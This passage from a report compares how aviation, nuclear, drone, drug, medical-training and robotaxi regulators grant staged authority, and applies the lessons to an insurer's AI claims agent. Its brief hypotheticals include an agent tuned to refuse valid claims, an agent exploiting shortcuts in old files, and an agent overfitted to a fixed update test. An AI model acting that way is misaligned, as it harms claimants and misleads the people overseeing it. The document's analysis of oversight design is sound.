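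### Approval without a service record

Boeing applied for a certificate for the 777 in 1990 and wanted permission for 180-minute flights from the aircraft's first day in service. The ordinary route would have required 250,000 engine-hours and then a year of 120-minute flights.

The FAA acknowledged that, historically, it had taken real airline service to expose problems that certification missed. But several recent aircraft had been reliable enough for ETOPS from the start, and the regulator concluded that a sufficiently demanding development programme could replace the record. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) set five requirements:

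- **Design:** Earlier aircraft had to be able to survive an engine shutdown. Boeing also had to design the 777's engines and their systems to prevent shutdowns.
- **Past failures:** It had to design out the problems that had caused shutdowns or diversions on previous aircraft.
- **Tests:** An engine had to run through 3,000 cycles of simulated flight, and a complete aircraft had to make 1,000 flights that imitated airline service.
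- **Results:** The failures in flight tests had to be similar in number and kind to those expected on aircraft that already had 180-minute approval.
- **Fixes:** Any problem that could affect ETOPS safety needed a proven solution before approval. Boeing had to report later problems promptly.

The FAA considered none of these sufficient alone. It chose 3,000 cycles because 99% of the problems that led to shutdowns on the aircraft it had previously evaluated had appeared within that many cycles.

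Two commenters objected that an aircraft should spend some time in service before being approved for 180 minutes. One suggested starting at 120 minutes and moving up after 20,000 engine-hours, or 50,000 for an engine with new technology. The FAA rejected this, and on 30 May 1995 it approved the version with Pratt & Whitney engines for 180 minutes, a week before the first commercial flight. FlightGlobal reported at the time that the European authorities were set to allow only 120. For the version with General Electric engines, they wanted 50,000 engine-hours of acceptable service before allowing 180, according to the aviation journalist Guy Norris. The two regulators disagreed about how much service experience the tests could replace.

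Boeing (2007) counted a million ETOPS flights by the 777 as of May 2007. The manufacturer has an interest in that number, and a count of flights doesn't give a failure rate, but it does show that the early approval led to sustained use.

However, when the FAA reviewed the tests in its *Special Conditions* (2003), a proposal to revise the rules for later 777s, it found that most of the early engine failures in service could have been discovered beforehand. Inspectors who took the test engines apart had noted some of the faults that later caused shutdowns and diversions, but had classed them as minor deviations and hadn't investigated how the faults might get worse.

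Only 91 of the 1,000 test flights lasted two hours or more, although the purpose was to approve the aircraft for long flights over oceans. The FAA's reason was that engines fail much more often during takeoff and climb, which many short flights test repeatedly. But short flights reveal little about problems that develop during hours of cruising, such as trapped water freezing. The current standard requires the test engine to be fully disassembled and the demonstration flights to include diversions of the maximum length. In the text reproduced by LegalFix, the engine test now adds three simulated diversions of that length to the 3,000 cycles.

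The insurance firm could make the same mistake by testing its agent on 1,000 baggage claims because they are quick to check, then letting it decide medical claims.

The 777 shows that a system can earn authority without relying only on its own record, but the substitute relied heavily on other aircraft's records. Engineers knew how earlier engines had failed, could change the design to prevent those failures, and had data on how long a test needed to be. A developer seeking similar treatment for a claims agent would need all three, and the data on test length would be especially hard to get. Repeated cycles expose wear in an engine, but an agent doesn't wear out, and its 3,001st claim may be unlike any of the first 3,000.

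Manufacturers must keep collecting evidence after early approval. Under the reporting rule reproduced by CustomsMobile, the manufacturer of a twin-engine aircraft approved this way must track and resolve problems for the fleet's first 250,000 engine-hours, and continue until the engine shutdown rate is stable at the required level. The ordinary route requires the same 250,000 engine-hours before approval. A middle route combines most of the early-approval work with at least 15,000 engine-hours of service.

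### Bringing a reactor to full power

A new reactor goes through its stages in months. After loading the fuel, the operator checks the control rods and cooling systems before starting a chain reaction. It then runs tests at low power, usually no more than 5% of full power. After that, it raises the power in steps, typically to about 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and holds at each level while staff compare measurements with limits set in advance.

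Unit 3 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia is a recent example. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, authorised fuel loading and operation in August 2022, and the operator loaded the fuel that October. Before the reactor started, tests revealed excessive vibration in some cooling-system pipes, which took time to fix. The chain reaction began on 6 March 2023. The unit first supplied the grid around the start of April, reached full power on 29 May and entered commercial service on 31 July.

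The NRC made its main decision before fuel loading. Its inspectors watched the later tests, but the operator's staff reviewed the results at each plateau and decided whether to continue. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation can make more of these decisions itself, because a standard licence condition lets it require its consent before a plant moves from one commissioning stage to the next.

Running a reactor at 25% power for a few days is useful because engineers have already calculated how it should behave and can check. A few days without an incident would be weak evidence of safety on their own. Engineers can measure, for example, how the chain reaction responds when the water gets warmer. If the result matches the calculation, they have more reason to trust the same calculation for 50% power. If it doesn't, they stop and find out why, even if nothing has gone wrong.

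The firm could borrow part of this method. Before the drafting stage, it could write down how often it expects adjusters to overturn the agent's drafts for each type of claim. If it predicts 2% for baggage claims and the actual rate is 7%, its understanding of the agent is wrong, and it should investigate before going further. However, the firm has no equivalent of reactor physics to connect the agent's behaviour at one stage with its behaviour at the next. Raising the payment limit from €200 to €2,000 may also attract a different kind of fraudster, whereas a reactor operator who raises the power doesn't face new adversaries as a result.

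### Permission that depends on place

European drone rules tie permission to the environment. The "specific" category covers flights too risky for the standard rules but not risky enough to need full certification. For these, an operator usually has to assess two risks. The ground risk depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people are below it. The air risk depends on how likely the drone is to meet other aircraft in that airspace. Together, these risks place the operation at one of six levels. At higher levels, the operator must provide stronger evidence about the drone, crew and procedures. The national authority then approves the operation within stated limits.

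The same drone can therefore need much more evidence to fly over a city than over farmland, because more people are at risk in the city, however many safe flights it has made over farmland.

ETOPS requirements also depend on where the aircraft flies. The FAA treats the Caribbean and western Atlantic as "benign" because they have many airports, reliable communications and stable weather, so it requires less there than for 75-minute ETOPS flights over the North Atlantic. It grants authority beyond 240 minutes only for named pairs of cities. An airline can get 207 minutes in the North Pacific, but only for individual flights when no suitable airport is available within 180 minutes. The FAA reasons that an airline shouldn't use longer diversion times where it doesn't need them.

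An insurer could similarly decide what evidence it needs about an agent by first assessing the claims the agent would handle. It could ask how much a wrong refusal would hurt the customer and how many claimants are likely to be dishonest. Claims are harder to sort by risk than drone flights, because a drone operator can consult a population map and an airspace chart, whereas a claim for a lost suitcase may turn out to include a bottle of heart medicine.

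### What makes these schemes work

ETOPS depends on engineers being able to recognise failures and trace them to a cause. The ordinary route requires an effective fix for each engine shutdown, unless nobody can find the cause, no fix is technically feasible or the fleet already meets the required rate. Learned agents only partly meet the condition that failures can be recognised and traced. If an agent exceeds its payment limit, the firm can block such payments outside the model. If it misreads a doctor's letter, the developer can retrain it, but can't inspect the retrained model to confirm that the cause has gone or that the training hasn't created a new fault elsewhere.

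Exposure seems easier to count for an agent, because the firm knows exactly how many claims the agent has handled. At 50 a day, that is 18,250 a year. But claims vary more than engine-hours do, so the count is a less reliable measure of experience. ETOPS also pools hours from every airline that uses the same combination of airframe and engine. A firm can't simply add another insurer's claims to its own total, because that insurer's agent may have different tools, customers and policy wording even if it runs on the same model.

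Compulsory reporting keeps the ETOPS count accurate. Manufacturers must report monthly on the world fleet, though the FAA can allow quarterly reports for an airplane-engine combination with a low shutdown rate. They must also investigate shutdowns attributable to their designs. Under the early-approval route, they must report lesser events too, including precautionary thrust reductions and unscheduled engine removals that point to a possible failure. AI agents have no comparable pooled monthly report, and a firm that finds an embarrassing error has reasons not to disclose it.

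An approved aircraft can change between gates, but only in a controlled way. When a manufacturer modifies an aircraft that got early approval, it may be able to limit the new problem-tracking to the systems it changed, plus the whole engine installation if the engine needs a new certificate. The firm can control changes to its agent by fixing the model version, tools and memory until the next gate, though it then goes without improvements. It can't limit tracking to the changed parts of a learned system in the same way. If a vendor retrains the model to read Thai police reports better, nobody can identify the part that decides medical claims and show that it is unchanged.

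The last condition is a regulator that can take permission away. The FAA monitors each combination's shutdown rate after approval. If the rate rises above the target, the agency asks the manufacturers what they are doing about it, and it can issue a legally binding airworthiness directive that requires repairs or withdraws the ETOPS approval. The firm can switch off its own agent, so the technical part of this condition is met, but the institutional part is weaker. The person who decides may be the head of claims, whose budget depends on keeping the agent running, and no outside body has granted that particular agent a comparable permission that it could withdraw.

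## Staged permission in medicine

The insurance firm's problem is more like drug regulation than aviation regulation. Engineers can calculate how an engine should behave before they run it, but chemists often can't tell from a molecule whether it will help a patient, so researchers have to give the drug to a few people first and then to more. Hospitals use a different method to decide how far to trust a trainee doctor. More recently, they have also had to decide how far to trust prediction software, which is more like an AI agent than any drug is.

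### Trial phases

An American drug developer has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing a new drug on people. The application includes animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for the trial. The agency has 30 days to review it and can impose a "clinical hold" if, for example, volunteers would face an unreasonable risk. The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, describes three phases before approval and one after it.

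| Phase | Main question | Participants | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How much of the drug can people tolerate, and what are its immediate side effects? | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work in people with the disease, and is it safe enough to test further? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | Does it benefit a specific group of patients, and does it have rarer or slower side effects? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |
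| 4 | What happens in wider use after approval? | Several thousand | Not fixed | Not applicable |

At these rates, of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1, about 70 reach phase 2, 23 reach phase 3 and only six or seven get through it. The figures are rough, and developers drop some drugs for commercial reasons, but passing an early phase is clearly weak evidence that a drug will pass the later ones.

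One reason is that each phase tests something different. Phase 1 volunteers are often healthy, so even a perfect result can't show that the drug treats the disease. By contrast, the three stages in the firm's plan differ mainly in how much authority the agent has. A plan closer to a drug trial would first test whether the agent stays within its limits, then whether it decides ordinary claims correctly, and finally whether travellers get better decisions than from adjusters alone.

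The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, called an indication, which names the disease and often the kind of patient. A manufacturer that wants to market a lung cancer drug for breast cancer needs new evidence. Doctors may legally prescribe it for breast cancer anyway, so the limits are looser in practice than on the label. The payment service that enforces the firm's limits does not allow such exceptions.

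### Stopping rules

Many phase 1 trials raise the dose by a rule. Three patients take a low dose, and if none has a serious reaction, the next three take a higher one. If one patient reacts, three more take the same dose, and the researchers raise the dose only if none of those three reacts. If two or more react, the researchers stop raising the dose.

This rule limits how many people get hurt, but it gives little evidence about any particular dose. Suppose a dose seriously harms 30% of patients. The chance that none of the first three patients is seriously harmed is 0.7³, or 34%. The chance that one is harmed and the next three aren't is another 15%. The dose would therefore pass about half the time.

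Larger trials often include interim analyses, in which statisticians look at the results at set points before the trial ends. *Dual‐Criterion Approach Incorporating Historical Information to Seek Accelerated Approval* explains that researchers can then stop the trial early if the drug is failing, which spares patients a useless treatment, or if it is working so well that other patients should have it sooner.

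Researchers have to set the rules for these analyses in advance, because each extra analysis adds another chance of a false positive. If a drug does nothing, a single analysis at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of finding an effect. If researchers run five evenly spaced analyses at that level and stop at the first apparent effect, the chance rises to about 14%. Researchers correct for this by requiring much stronger results in the early analyses. An independent committee usually sees the interim data instead of the company running the trial, so that the company can't adjust its plans to fit them.

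A head of claims who checks the agent's error rate every Friday and promotes the agent after its first good week makes the same mistake. She could avoid it by setting the decision date in advance, or by requiring a better result if she decides early. Some evidence also takes time to appear. In a cancer trial, too few patients may have died by the interim analysis to support a conclusion. Similarly, a traveller whose claim the agent wrongly refuses may not appeal for months.

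### How much evidence the last gate needs

For decades the FDA normally expected two convincing phase 3 trials. With the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of looking beneficial in one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of looking beneficial in both of two independent trials. But two trials by the same company may share a design flaw, which would make it more likely that both give a false positive.

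The agency has now relaxed this requirement. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) point out that the law has allowed approval on one good trial plus supporting evidence since 1997. The supporting evidence might come from animal models, similar drugs or records of ordinary care. Makary was the FDA's commissioner and Prasad a senior deputy. AP (2026) described the new default as part of an effort to make some products available faster.

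A second trial adds a large expense. *From Signal to Certainty*, an article on drugs for the lung disease COPD, puts the median cost of a pivotal trial at about $19 million. It accepts that one trial may be enough in some cases, provided that companies finish their follow-up studies on time and regulators enforce this. The FDA has more than 30 years of experience approving drugs on less evidence in exchange for follow-up studies.

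### Permission before proof

Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious diseases. These approvals rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients but isn't itself the benefit. For cancer drugs, this is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink. The company can start selling the drug, but must run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or better. If the trial confirms a benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one; otherwise, it can withdraw the approval.

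The insurance firm would be doing much the same if it let the agent pay medical claims because the agent's drafts usually matched the adjusters' decisions. Agreement with adjusters is a surrogate for deciding claims correctly, since adjusters make mistakes too. The firm might promise to have independent doctors review a sample of claims later, but it might not keep that promise.

Three recent studies followed cancer drugs after accelerated approval. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) checked the August 2024 status of every indication approved this way from 1992 to 2022. Edward Cliff and colleagues looked at indications that had had at least five years for a confirmatory trial, in work summarised in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*. In *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported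 by single-arm trials*, Du, Zhang and Yang (2026) tracked outcomes up to August 2025 for approvals based on trials with no comparison group.

| Study | US cancer indications | Converted | Withdrawn | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibau and colleagues | 166 approved in 1992–2022 | 61% | 18% | 20% |
| Cliff and colleagues | 46 approved in 2013–2017 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Du and colleagues | 161 approved by August 2025 | 44% | 14% | 42% |

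The last row looks worst partly because it includes recent approvals whose trials aren't due yet. Of its 67 open cases, 18 had passed their deadline.

Conversion to regular approval also overstates success. In Cliff's sample, 63% of the indications had regular approval, but only 43% had shown a clinical benefit. For seven drugs, the FDA had converted the approval based on tumour shrinkage, the same surrogate it had accepted the first time. Tibau and colleagues found that 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials behind conversions showed longer survival. Patients can benefit in other ways, and 47% of the trials that could be assessed on a European rating scale fell in its top category, but 23% fell in the lowest.

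Withdrawals were slow in the Tibau study, taking a median of 3.8 years from approval, and a quarter took nearly eight years or more. The delay may be shrinking, since Cliff's team found it fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years for drugs approved between 2013 and 2017.

Later evidence usually arrives, but often late, and it is sometimes weaker than originally promised. In a few cases it never arrives. Of the 23 withdrawals that Du and colleagues examined, two followed trials that couldn't recruit enough patients and three followed a failure to supply the required data.

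### Why the second trial stalls

Approval can make the confirmatory trial harder to run. A patient who can get the drug from her doctor has little reason to join a trial in which she may receive a placebo. FDA therefore generally intends to require the trial to have begun before it grants accelerated approval, according to its draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025). It may require the company to finish enrolment before approval if recruitment is likely to be especially difficult afterwards. Congress gave the agency this power in December 2022.

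Starting the confirmatory trial early does seem to go with faster conversion to regular approval. Tibau and colleagues found that conversion took a median of 2.8 years when the trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, compared with 5.6 years when it wasn't. This doesn't prove that starting early caused the difference, because companies may be quicker to begin trials of drugs they expect to do well.

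Withdrawing a drug can take years even after a confirmatory trial fails. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, because a trial had shown fewer deliveries before 37 weeks. The confirmatory trial did not verify a benefit, and the agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020. The manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022, according to the FDA. The FDA withdrew approval on 6 April 2023, according to AHA's *FDA withdraws approval for premature birth drug* (2023). Makena had been on the market for 12 years, including more than two after the drug centre proposed withdrawing it.

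Even so, the FDA should not necessarily have waited for proof every time. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* that 178,708 people on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, received cancer drugs during the early-access period. About 17% took them for uses that companies or the FDA later withdrew, and 45% took them for uses that extended survival. Early access gained an estimated 76,164 years of life, but three approvals accounted for 68% of those years.

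*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable view. In records of ordinary care, most of the accelerated-approval drugs studied did better than existing treatments. Several of the researchers work for the drug company Genentech, and patients who get a new drug can differ from those who don't, which could bias the comparison. However, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* notes that drugs approved by the FDA's faster routes more often need safety warnings or other action later.

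The case for early permission depends on how badly people need it. A patient with an untreatable cancer may die before better evidence comes in, whereas a traveller with a medical claim can usually get a decision from an adjuster in the meantime. The firm therefore has less reason than the FDA to authorise first and confirm later.

If the insurer does so anyway, it should start the confirming study before it gives the agent authority, because once it has moved the adjusters to other jobs, it will have nobody to compare the agent with. It could send a random 5% of claims to adjusters who don't see the agent's decision, and keep doing so after the agent has authority.

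### Trusting a trainee task by task

Hospitals let trainee doctors do more as they improve, and many now organise this around entrustable professional activities. Each is a unit of real work, such as performing a heart ultrasound, that a hospital can hand over fully to a trainee who has shown the necessary competence. *The Role of Entrustable Professionals Activities in the Training of Specialists* (Romão, 2022) explains that teachers wanted them because official lists of the knowledge, skills and attitudes a doctor needs had grown too long for supervisors to assess every item, but supervisors could still watch a trainee do a job.

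A five-level scale is common, as *Proposed definition of competencies for surgical neuro-oncology training* notes:

1. The trainee watches.
2. The trainee does the activity while a supervisor is present and ready to step in.
3. The trainee does it with a supervisor nearby who comes if needed.
4. The trainee does it alone.
5. The trainee supervises others.

The level of supervision is set for each activity, so a trainee may take a patient's history alone but need someone in the room when draining fluid from around the heart. The level can also depend on the setting. *Developing entrustable professional activities for family medicine training in South Africa* recommends stating whether an activity takes place in a clinic or a district hospital.

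The South African programme began with specific skills and moved to larger units, such as running a clinic, to keep the total to 30 to 40 activities over four years. The insurance firm must also choose how broad to make each permission. "Decide travel claims" is too broad to assess, but a separate permission for every illness and country would be unmanageable. Hsu and colleagues had the same problem, since a bank could need hundreds of Profiles under their scheme.

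Studies of clinical teachers find that supervisors base their trust on conscientiousness, truthfulness and discernment as well as skill. Discernment includes knowing when to ask for help, which matters because a supervisor in another room depends on the trainee to call. But *It does not have to be either or!*, an article on assessing competence in medicine, observes that supervisors' decisions are subjective ratings, usually made without first watching the trainee in a comprehensive, structured way.

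In *Can I leave the theatre?* (2014), Weller and colleagues found that anaesthetists judged trainees more consistently when asked how closely they would need to supervise them than when giving conventional marks. One supervisor's view is still a poor basis for a decision. *Medical education and training within congenital cardiology* recommends assessing each activity several times with increasing complexity, and the South African programme calls for several assessors. Even consistent ratings can be inaccurate, because supervisors could all overrate a likeable trainee.

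The insurance firm could ask its adjusters the anaesthetists' question. After reviewing a draft, the adjuster would record whether she changed it and whether she would have been content for the agent to send it without her. Several adjusters should do this, since any one adjuster may be lenient or may have stopped reading the drafts.

### Entrusting tasks to AI tools

*Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the same approach for AI tools that help to train health professionals. Its co-author Olle ten Cate introduced entrustable professional activities (EPAs). According to *AI-PACE* (McGrath, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the proposal would have educators assess a tool's ability, integrity and benevolence, much as they assess a trainee's.

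Ability carries over easily to AI tools, but integrity and benevolence need translation. A supervisor can test whether a tool cites sources that exist and admits when it lacks information, and could call that integrity. Benevolence is harder, because a tool may serve the interests of the company that sells it. Gin and colleagues warn that commercial motives could shape how the professions teach. For the claims agent, the comparable question is whether anyone has tuned it to save the insurer money by refusing valid claims.

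*Generative Language Models in Medical Education* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) builds on the proposal with six levels, 0 to 5, ordered by how much damage an unreviewed error could do. At level 1, a tool does clerical work such as formatting and summarising. At level 5, it informs serious decisions about students, with local testing, a log and a right of appeal. Level 0 is for jobs that no AI tool should currently do alone, such as grading or admissions. Another proposal, *SCALES-AI*, rates tools by educational task in emergency medicine. Both proposals concern teaching. In patient care, some AI systems already renew prescriptions under staged review by doctors.

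A trainee's understanding carries over between tasks in ways that a model's may not. A young doctor who learns why kidney disease changes the safe dose of one drug will probably think about the kidneys before prescribing another. Supervisors rely on this when they watch a trainee handle a few cases and then trust them with many. A model might answer an exam question about kidney disease correctly and still overlook the condition when it appears in a badly scanned letter. Patil and colleagues warn that a model can pass examinations and then fail when faced with local protocols, ambiguous patient accounts or incomplete information.

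This difference is one of degree. Trainees' skills also depend on context, which is why hospitals entrust them with each activity separately, and large AI models can do many tasks that nobody trained them for individually. But supervisors were once trainees themselves and have a fair idea which abilities go together, while they have no comparable experience with models. If a human adjuster is excellent at baggage claims, the head of claims can guess how she'll handle a simple medical one. The same guess about an agent is much less safe, so the firm should test the agent on medical claims even when it would let the adjuster handle them without testing her first.

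Patil and colleagues also warn that an AI system doesn't learn from a supervisor's correction, isn't accountable and may get worse without warning after an update. The first point is too strong for an agent that stores corrections in memory or whose developer retrains it, but such an agent then differs somewhat from the system the supervisor assessed.

### When prediction software changes hospitals

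Software that predicts illness has shown what can happen when a learned system moves to a new setting. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on past records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 63% of the time. Random scores would give 50%, and Epic's own documents reported between 76% and 83%.

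At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so a doctor who responded to every alert would have examined about eight patients for each case found.

The move to a new hospital may not explain the whole drop. The Michigan team defined sepsis differently from Epic, which changes what counts as a correct prediction. Epic also objected that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. That objection is fair, but it implies that results from the original hospitals weren't enough to justify switching the model on elsewhere.

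A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), found a subtler fault. The model did about as well as a coin toss when judged only on its scores from before doctors had recognised the illness. It seems to have relied on signs that doctors were already suspicious, such as the tests they had ordered, so its warnings added little.

The insurance firm could make the same mistake if it tests the agent on last year's files. When an adjuster doubts a claim, she asks for a police report or a second receipt, and these requests stay in the file. An agent could learn that claims with such requests are usually refused. It would then do well in the test but badly on new claims, which no adjuster has questioned yet.

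Many hospitals still don't test predictive models on their own patients. Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. Formulas exist for how much evidence from one hospital should count at another, but they require an estimate of how similar the two hospitals are, which only local data can supply.

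### Silent trials

A hospital can test predictive software without putting patients at risk. In a silent trial, the software runs on current patients but the doctors treating them don't see its predictions. Researchers later compare the predictions with what happened.

Kwong and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tried this with a model that used kidney images to predict which infants had a blockage. The model had scored 90% in development on the measure used for the sepsis model, but it scored 50% in the silent trial, no better than chance. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the format of the images had changed. After the team dealt with these problems, the model scored between 85% and 91% on two further silent datasets. If the hospital had relied on the original result, doctors would have received useless predictions.

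Silent trials vary a lot. In *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (2026), Tikhomirov and colleagues found 75 silent evaluations. Most reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer described checking the predictions against clinicians' findings about the patients. The evaluations included little about how staff would use the software.

The firm could add a silent stage before the drafting stage. The agent would decide each new claim in the background, and an adjuster would decide the same claim without seeing the agent's answer. This would give a cleaner comparison than drafting, because an adjuster who has read a fluent draft may just go along with it. It would also avoid the problem with old files, as long as the agent sees each claim before the adjuster adds anything.

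Silent trials work better for software that makes a single prediction than for agents. If the agent would have asked the traveller for another document, nobody sends the request, so the firm can only guess how the traveller would have replied and how the agent would have handled the rest of the case. The trial also can't show how adjusters would react to the agent's mistakes or how fraudsters would adapt to the agent. To learn those things, the firm needs supervised work with real consequences, but a silent trial can screen out a plainly unsuitable agent first.

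### Approving changes in advance

A local test covers only the version that the hospital tested, but software makers want to update their products. A medical device company normally has to go back to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For a learned system that improves with new data, this could mean repeated reviews or a product frozen at its first version.

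The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in 2022 and the agency explained in final guidance on AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application, and if the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission. A plan has three parts:

- **The changes:** The manufacturer lists the specific modifications it intends to make, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner.
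- **The protocol:** It explains how it will collect data, retrain and test the system, what results the new version must achieve, and how it will release the update and inform users.
- **The impact assessment:** It weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol controls those risks.

The changes must keep the device within its intended use. For instance, a company could retrain a lung tumour detection tool to work with more scanners, but it couldn't use the plan to make the tool recommend treatment. If the new version fails its tests, the company can't release it under the plan.

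The insurance firm could write a similar plan for its claims agent. The vendor could update the model only after the new version had decided 1,000 past claims whose correct answers had been independently verified, and only if it wrongly refused no more medical claims than the old version. The firm would keep the old version in case something went wrong later. A new payment tool or a new type of insurance would fall outside the plan and need a fresh decision.

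This works for updates that the firm knows about and can test before they take effect. It works less well if the vendor changes a hosted model without notice, so the firm would need a contract that lets it stay on a fixed version. The 1,000 claims must also stay representative. If the firm uses the same claims for every update, the developers may gradually tune the agent to them, and if customers start travelling to different countries, the test will no longer cover the claims that come in. Finally, the firm has to predict which abilities an update might affect, which is much harder for a general-purpose model than for a tool that only reads scans.

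## Robotaxis: permission city by city for a learned system

A robotaxi carries paying passengers without a human driver. Robotaxis are the largest case so far of a learned system gaining authority one place at a time, and unlike most hospital software, they act on their own predictions. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is far ahead of its competitors. It first offered driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) gives a total of 15 metropolitan areas by November 2026. Much of the driving depends on learned models.

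### California's three permits

In California, a company first tests its cars with a trained driver behind the wheel, then tests them without one, and only then applies to run a commercial service. Each step needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which revised its rules in April 2026. For ordinary cars, the company must log at least 50,000 miles in autonomous mode at each of the two testing steps, according to a law firm's summary, Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Fifty test cars driving 100 miles a day would finish a step in ten days. The minimum ensures some practice on the road but can't establish that the cars are safe, since research Sidley cites suggests that showing a low death rate would take hundreds of millions of miles.

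The DMV relies more on the company's safety case. This has to cover part failures, situations the system misjudges even though every part works, the safety of the AI itself, cybersecurity and daily operations. To grant a commercial permit, the DMV must be satisfied that the cars don't pose an "unreasonable risk". The law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the rules don't define this phrase. A robotaxi company has no set crash rate to meet, unlike an airline that wants to fly three hours from an airport, which has to meet a specific engine shutdown rate.

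Each permit applies to a stated operating domain. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the company must certify that its cars can't drive themselves outside that domain. The limits can vary widely between companies. Inside Global Tech's *CPUC Issues Its First Autonomous Vehicle Drivered Deployment Permits* (2022) describes early permits for paid rides with a safety driver. Cruise could use selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. at up to 30 miles per hour. Waymo could operate at any hour in parts of two counties at up to 65 miles per hour. Neither could drive in heavy fog or heavy rain.

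A company needs new approval before it makes any of seven changes:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher
- a new area
- the removal of a listed restriction, such as fog
- a new vehicle model
- different days or hours

To add an area, a company must update its safety case and drive at least 25,000 more test miles across the intended domain, with or without a test driver. The minimum is the same for one suburb as for half of Southern California, though the DMV can ask for more information.

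New software isn't on the list, so Waymo can retrain a model and send it to every car without applying for a new permit, as long as none of the seven things changes. California therefore controls where the system drives much more tightly than it controls changes to the system. By contrast, a medical device maker needs the FDA to approve its plan for such updates in advance.

The rules require a heavy truck to cover 500,000 miles at each testing step. Up to 400,000 of those miles can come from other states if the company reports them in the detail California requires. An ordinary car has to cover its minimum distance in the intended domain under a California testing permit. Its record in Phoenix can support the safety case but can't count toward that minimum.

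### A second regulator

A robotaxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers. The CPUC allows fares in its deployment programmes but not in its pilot programmes, and it requires a passenger safety plan for its driverless programmes. A new company must also submit a "30-day attestation", meant to ensure that its fleet has some experience on California's roads before it takes passengers.

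Los Angeles's transport department wanted companies to provide a new attestation when they made certain changes, such as adding freeways. Waymo replied that the attestation's purpose was to ensure on-road experience, which a company already carrying passengers has. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision from September, agreed with Waymo.

A fleet can have driven millions of miles on city streets and hardly any next to freeway construction crews, but Waymo argued as though a fleet either has experience or lacks it. Two months after the proposal, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. Another 30 days might not have prevented the ban, since the cars had already spent months on freeways, but the ban does show that freeways required separate evidence.

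Permission in California has also become less local. In November 2025 the DMV extended Waymo's area from parts of the Bay Area and Los Angeles to the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, as CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reported. In August 2026 the CPUC approved a passenger safety plan for an expanded area and a new vehicle, according to its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). Waymo chooses which cities to open first within the permitted area, so the company now decides some of the staging.

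### When the company decides

Sidley describes California as the only state that requires a specific number of test miles. In Texas, a 2025 law requires companies to get state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles, but they get it largely by certifying, for example, that the vehicles are insured, can obey traffic laws and can stop safely if the system fails. Texas cities can't add their own rules. Waymo therefore mostly decided for itself whether it was ready to open in San Antonio.

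The company knows its cars better than any regulator does, and a serious crash would badly damage its business. But it also wants to expand before its competitors, so it has the same conflict of interest as the insurance firm's head of claims.

Waymo usually enters a city in stages of its own. Specialists first drive the cars, then driverless cars carry employees, and finally members of the public can ride. Waymo decides separately whether to release new software. Under its approval guidelines, published in 2025, reviewers assess how much risk would remain if the new version went into service. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) reports that the company also monitors cars after approval to check that they perform as well as the reviewers expected.

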